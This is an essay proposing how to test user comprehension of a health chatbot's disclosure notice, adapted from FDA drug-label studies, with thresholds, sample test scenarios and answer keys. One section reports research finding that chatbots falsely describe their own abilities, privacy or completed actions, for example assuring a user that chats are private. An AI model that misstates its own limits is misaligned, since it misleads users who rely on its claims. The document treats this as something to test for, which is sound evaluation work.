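- Tansy sometimes makes up an answer. A made-up answer looks just like a true one. Check with a pharmacist or doctor before you act on it.
- Tansy cannot examine you. It knows only what you type.
- Our staff may read your chats. Your doctor does not see them.
- Tansy may not know about recent changes, such as drug recalls.

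The opening line is an introduction, and the other five are the messages to test. The disclosure advises asking a pharmacist because some people in Kelley and colleagues' survey complained that they didn't know how they were supposed to check an answer.

| Message | Threshold | Cap on critical confusions | Example of a critical confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call 911 for the listed symptoms | 90% | 5% | Ask Tansy first whether it is serious |
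| It may make up an answer | 90% | 5% | A detailed answer must be right |
| It cannot examine you | 85% | 10% | Tansy would notice if something were wrong with you |
| Staff may read your chats | 85% | 10% | Nobody but the user can see them |
| It may not know recent facts | 80% | 10% | Tansy always has the latest recalls |

The thresholds follow the pattern of the FDA's naloxone study. The message about calling 911 has the highest threshold because a delay can kill. The message about recent facts has the lowest because someone who knows that any answer may be made up already has a reason to check for recalls. The privacy message falls in between because misunderstanding it rarely injures anyone, but users can't take back what they have typed.

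The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of correct answers must meet the threshold, and the upper bound of the interval for the rate of critical confusions must not exceed the cap. With 600 participants, a 90% threshold requires at least 555 correct answers, an 85% threshold 528 and an 80% threshold 500. A 5% cap allows at most 19 critical confusions, and a 10% cap allows 45.

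### Two sample scenarios

Interviewers follow the usual rules for drug labels, with the notice in front of the participant and open questions about invented people.

To test the 911 message, the interviewer says, "Denise is 58. She is asking Tansy about a recipe when her left arm suddenly goes weak. Nothing hurts. According to the notice, what should Denise do first?" The interviewer then asks, "Why do you say that?"

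Testers could check whether people understand the message about made-up answers by asking: "Marcus takes blood pressure tablets. He asks Tansy whether he can take a cold medicine with them. Tansy gives a clear, detailed answer that says it is safe. According to the notice, what does that tell Marcus about whether it is safe?" They could then ask, "Why do you say that?"

| Score | Denise | Marcus |
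|---|---|---|
| Correct | Call 911 first, because sudden weakness is on the list | He can't tell, because a made-up answer would look the same |
| Acceptable | Call 911 first, for another sensible reason | The answer may be false, so he should ask a pharmacist |
| Incorrect | Call her doctor tomorrow, or "I don't know" | "It can be wrong sometimes," with nothing more |
| Critical confusion | Describe the weakness to Tansy and see what it says, or wait for Tansy to call 911 | It is safe, because Tansy sounds sure or would have said if it didn't know |

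Correct and acceptable answers both count toward the threshold, but the developer reports them separately. An answer such as "It can be wrong sometimes" is too vague to count.

Denise has a weak arm instead of chest pain because most people would probably call 911 for chest pain without reading anything. Another 200 participants answer the same questions without seeing the notice, to measure what people already know. The practice of using this kind of control group comes from advertising cases rather than drug studies.

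The developer should also write several versions of each scenario and give each participant one at random. Otherwise it could reword the notice until it happened to fit Denise's case.

### The sample

Of the 600 participants, 200 have limited literacy, as measured by a reading test. Among these 200, each message must also meet a minimum ten points below its main threshold, a requirement that drug studies don't have. The developer gives everyone a short test of AI knowledge but sets no quota based on the scores, because nobody has shown that low scorers misunderstand notices more often.

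This sample would be hard to recruit through an online panel. Zhou and colleagues recruited 500 participants through the research platform Prolific, of whom 55% had at least a bachelor's degree and only 24 were 65 or older. Older people take more medicines, so a health chatbot's notice matters more to them.

### One message fails

Suppose the test gives these results. Bold marks a miss.

| Message | Threshold | Correct or acceptable | Lower bound | Critical confusions (most allowed) | Lower bound, limited literacy (floor) |
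|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call 911 | 90% | 547 (91.2%) | **88.6%** | **31** (19) | **78.7%** (80%) |
| Made-up answers | 90% | 563 (93.8%) | 91.6% | 9 (19) | 85.0% (80%) |
| Cannot examine you | 85% | 552 (92.0%) | 89.5% | 14 (45) | 81.0% (75%) |
| Staff may read chats | 85% | 541 (90.2%) | 87.5% | 22 (45) | 78.2% (75%) |
| Recent facts | 80% | 519 (86.5%) | 83.5% | 12 (45) | 72.1% (70%) |

Only 402 people (67%) got all five right, which the developer reports although that figure has no threshold.

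The 911 message misses its threshold by eight answers. The 31 critical confusions make it much harder for the developer to argue that this is close enough, as FDA did for naloxone, because the people who made them would lose time by consulting the chatbot during a possible stroke.

The developer then reads the wrong answers. Suppose 24 of the 31 people said Denise should describe her arm to Tansy, and many of them pointed to the opening line, "Tansy can help you decide when you need care." That line has weakened the warning below it, much as one cancer warning on Opill's label weakened another. The developer deletes it, changes the warning to "Call 911 before you ask Tansy anything," and tries the new version on two groups of ten.

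The developer then repeats the full test with 600 new people and all five messages. This time the 911 message passes, with 572 people getting it right and 10 critical confusions. The number who get the message about made-up answers right drops from 563 to 556, one more than it needs to pass. The developer would have missed this near failure if it had retested only the sentence it changed.

The number of retests needs a limit. A message that exactly 90% of the public understands has a 2.5% chance of passing a single test, but as much as a 22% chance of passing at least one of ten. The developer could allow itself two attempts and publish both results. If both fail, it would have to change the product, for example by having Tansy stop and show a 911 button whenever a user mentions a listed symptom.

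### Would you rely on it for your own question?

Tansy's users decide whether to use it for each question, whereas people decide only once whether an over-the-counter drug suits them. The self-selection stage therefore has to test users' decisions about individual questions.

The developer recruits 250 people who take at least three prescription medicines, without telling them why it chose them. After reading the notice, each person writes down one question they have had about a medicine and one about food, sleep or exercise. For each question, an interviewer asks, "Is it okay for you to act on Tansy's answer to this without checking it with anyone?" and then, "Why do you say that?" Afterward, a pharmacist who doesn't know what the person decided takes their medical history and judges whether the answer to each question needed checking.

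FDA's usual 90% threshold for deselection would apply to questions where the AI's answer needs checking. If 200 people are tested, at least 189 must say that it is not okay to rely on the answer without checking it, so that the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is above 90%.

The test includes everyday questions because someone could answer "no, I'd check with my doctor" to every question and sound responsible. A person who won't ask Tansy what to have for breakfast is avoiding the product without having learned when to doubt it. The developer should report how many people wrongly rule out harmless questions, even if it sets no threshold for that mistake.

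### Asking the product about its own limits

Unlike a box of painkillers, a chatbot can contradict its own disclosure. A user who has read that staff may see their chats might still ask Tansy, "This is just between us, right?" If Tansy says yes, many users will probably believe it because it answered their exact question.

Chatbots sometimes make false statements about themselves. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) used a second AI model to check 6,674 chatbot responses from 45 people's everyday conversations. The problems it repeatedly flagged included false claims about the chatbot's abilities, access or completed actions, though the second model's judgments were only roughly reliable.

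A model may also be poor at identifying its own limits. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), researchers asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would get wrong. Nearly all of them wrote questions they could easily answer, and one small model's question was about the capital of France. Newer models may do better, but a developer shouldn't assume so. *AwarenessBench* (2026) describes a way to check, in which researchers ask a model a question, ask it in a separate conversation whether it could answer that question correctly, and compare the two responses. They repeat this five times per question because a model's responses vary.

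For Tansy, the developer could proceed as follows:

1. Engineers write down the facts behind the notice, such as whether Tansy can view photos, how long the company stores chats and who can open them.
2. Testers write many ways in which a user might ask about each fact, including pushy ones such as "So nobody reads this?"
3. Tansy answers each question many times in fresh conversations.
4. Scorers mark each answer as agreeing with the facts, avoiding the question or contradicting the facts.

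Scorers need a rule for what counts as a false claim. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has one that would suit Tansy. It counts claims to abilities the chatbot lacks and promises it can't plausibly keep, such as keeping information private. It excludes claims to abilities the chatbot has, such as searching the internet, and claims too vague to have a concrete meaning.

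Thresholds can be far stricter for Tansy than for people, because it can answer thousands of questions in an hour. That is enough to check a limit of 0.1%, and ordinary interview studies are too small for that. Twenty answers to one question are not really independent, so writing more questions is better than repeating a few.

A language model could do the first round of scoring, but people need to check its scores. Elangovan and colleagues tested their model on conversations they had labeled by hand. It correctly judged whether a conversation had any problem 75% of the time, compared with 71% for a human annotator. Comparing Tansy's answers with a list of facts should be easier than spotting 14 kinds of harm, but two people should still read every answer that the model marks as a contradiction and a random sample of the rest.

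### Watching people use it

People can click through a warning without changing what they do. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a study of 669 writers, some of whom saw a pop-up about how AI can distort their writing. These writers had to acknowledge it before editing an AI-written paragraph and again before choosing between versions. The pop-ups had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

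Elangovan and colleagues tested warnings in real use with a browser tool that flagged possible problems under chatbot responses. The tool ran invisibly for one week and showed its warnings the next. Nearly all of the 45 participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, but their behavior did not clearly change. They could earn up to $40 by rating the warnings, which probably made them more attentive than ordinary users would be.

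Before opening Tansy to everyone, the developer could release it to 2,400 people for eight weeks and randomly assign them to three groups of 800:

- One group sees "AI can make mistakes" under every answer.
- Another sees the full notice when it signs up, then a one-line version under every answer.
- The last sees the full notice when it signs up, then a short reminder only on questions about medicines or symptoms. The reminder's wording and appearance vary.

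The developer would record how often people open the sources under an answer about medicines, and ask them a day later whether they had checked the answer with anyone. In the first and last weeks, it would also ask them what Tansy does when it doesn't know something, with no notice on the screen.

The last question measures habituation. Research summarized in *AI Watchdog* (2026) suggests that people get used to repeated warnings and that varying a warning's appearance can slow this. But each version of the reminder is new text, so it has to pass the comprehension test before release.

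A limited release is too small to test the rarest dangers. In the pilot of GOV.UK Chat's app version, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks, or about one a week each, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). At that rate, Tansy's 2,400 users would ask about 19,000 questions. If one in 500 mentioned a listed symptom, there would be 38 cases. Even if all 38 people called 911 immediately, the true failure rate could be as high as 9%. The developer also couldn't show someone with chest pain a weaker notice for the sake of an experiment, so Tansy would have to tell all three groups to call 911.

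The GDS pilots show how much a developer can learn by combining methods. For the earlier web version, which had 10,136 users, the team ran 99 usability tests with timed tasks, had 15 people keep diaries for a week and scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. The team found, for example, that people sometimes phrased questions in ways the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence, so it had the chatbot ask clarifying questions.

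### When to test again

GDS also reports that GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%. A notice warning users to expect about one inaccurate answer in four would have become badly outdated, because the rate fell to about one in ten. Tansy's developer therefore needs rules for which tests each kind of change requires.

FDA's list of reasons for a new label study suggests some reasons to retest an AI disclosure. One is that a drug has a new active ingredient but is sold under a brand name people associate with a different ingredient. The AI equivalent happens every few months, when a company puts a new model behind the same product name.

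| FDA's reason for a new study | Equivalent for Tansy | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New use | Tansy starts reading photos of rashes | Comprehension test, because "it knows only what you type" is now false |
| New target population | The app opens to teenagers, or in Spanish | Comprehension test with the new group |
| New strength | Tansy starts giving doses that it used to refuse to give | Decisions about one's own question |
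| Substantive change to the label | New wording, or a redesign that moves the notice | Comprehension test for wording, limited release for placement |
| New ingredient under a familiar name | A new model | Questions to Tansy about itself |
| A leaflet becomes necessary | The notice links to a longer page | Comprehension test of that page |

Two further triggers for retesting have no model in drug labeling. One is a large change, in either direction, in Tansy's error rate on a fixed set of health questions. If Tansy became much more accurate, a notice that tells everyone to ask a pharmacist could do users more harm than good. The other is time. A notice that once passed may stop working as people learn more about chatbots or pick up new misconceptions, so the developer could repeat the comprehension test every two years even if Tansy hadn't changed.

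For most updates, the developer would only have to repeat the automated questions, which might take a day. It would need new interviews only if a message was no longer true or the notice changed.

### Participants who get a chatbot to answer

Online surveys are faster than interviews, but some respondents use language models to fill them in. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), 250 people answered a survey about drones on Prolific or on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another site where people do small paid tasks. The researchers recorded copying and pasting, and suspected participants of using AI if they copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. In the ordinary five-minute survey, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

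One multiple-choice question in the survey checked whether people had understood a paragraph. Of those suspected of using AI to answer the survey, 67.4% got it right, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. The lower score seems surprising, because the three leading chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried all answered the question correctly. Xu and Malkin think that some people used AI for the open questions and clicked carelessly through the rest.

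The gap may be due more to the sites than to AI. Based on the study's percentages, about 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, which had problems with careless respondents long before chatbots.

The measured comprehension rate could rise or fall as a result. If a fifth of the sample scored 67.4% and the rest 90.9%, the overall rate would be 86%, and the notice would fail a 90% threshold that it deserved to pass. But if a fifth of the sample used a chatbot that answered everything correctly, a notice that only 85% of the others understood would score 88%. The developer could not tell from the score alone which had happened.

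Detection is also imprecise. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. That is far more than Xu and Malkin's 8%, but it counts any attempt, and people copy and paste for innocent reasons. Blocking copying and pasting doesn't solve the problem. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question. Politely asking participants not to use AI might help. Xu and Malkin suspected none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked, compared with 4 of the 50 they didn't, though a difference that small could be chance.

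Dropping every response suspected of being written with a chatbot could exclude people who used one because they found the text hard to read, and they are among the people a comprehension test most needs to include.

Tansy's developer should therefore use online surveys only for early drafts and conduct the 600 interviews aloud, in person or by video. A participant on a video call could still consult a chatbot, but doing so would be slower and easier to notice.

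### Cost, speed and who runs the test

Online research is quick and cheap. Kelley and colleagues finished their survey in a week, and Zhou and colleagues paid 540 people $6 each, or $3,240 in total. Interviews take much longer. FDA contractors needed about ten weeks for the naloxone interviews and submitted their report two months after the last one.

Paying each person $40, the amount naloxone participants received, would cost $66,000 across the two rounds for Tansy, the control group and the 250 people with their own questions. Recruiters, interviewers and scorers would probably cost several times that. The total would be a lot for a two-person startup but very little for a large AI company.

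Time is the bigger obstacle. The process could easily take nine months from first draft to limited release, and the leading companies replace their models faster than that. The process works only if the notice covers limits that successive models share, such as the inability to examine anyone, and automated tests catch the other limits. The developer can also release its product in stages while it learns. GOV.UK Chat had two public pilots before GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) announced in May that it was opening to users of the government's app.

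GDS tested its own notice, as most developers would. Its later post, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), reports that users' feedback guided the team as it shortened Chat's introduction for the app to three messages. The post gives no new figure for how many people understand that answers can be wrong, so outsiders might want more evidence.

A better arrangement would separate the people who score the answers from those who want the notice to pass, as FDA did for naloxone. FDA reviewers took a random sample of a tenth of the participants and checked the coding of selected answers against the transcripts. Tansy's developer could pay an outside research firm to conduct and score the 600 interviews, and a second firm to rescore 60 of them.

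Tansy's developer could also publicly register its thresholds, scoring rules and planned number of attempts before the first interview. Elangovan and colleagues registered their analysis plan this way on a free website and listed where they later departed from it. With no regulator to check its scoring, the developer could at least publish every wrong answer word for word so that others could check it.
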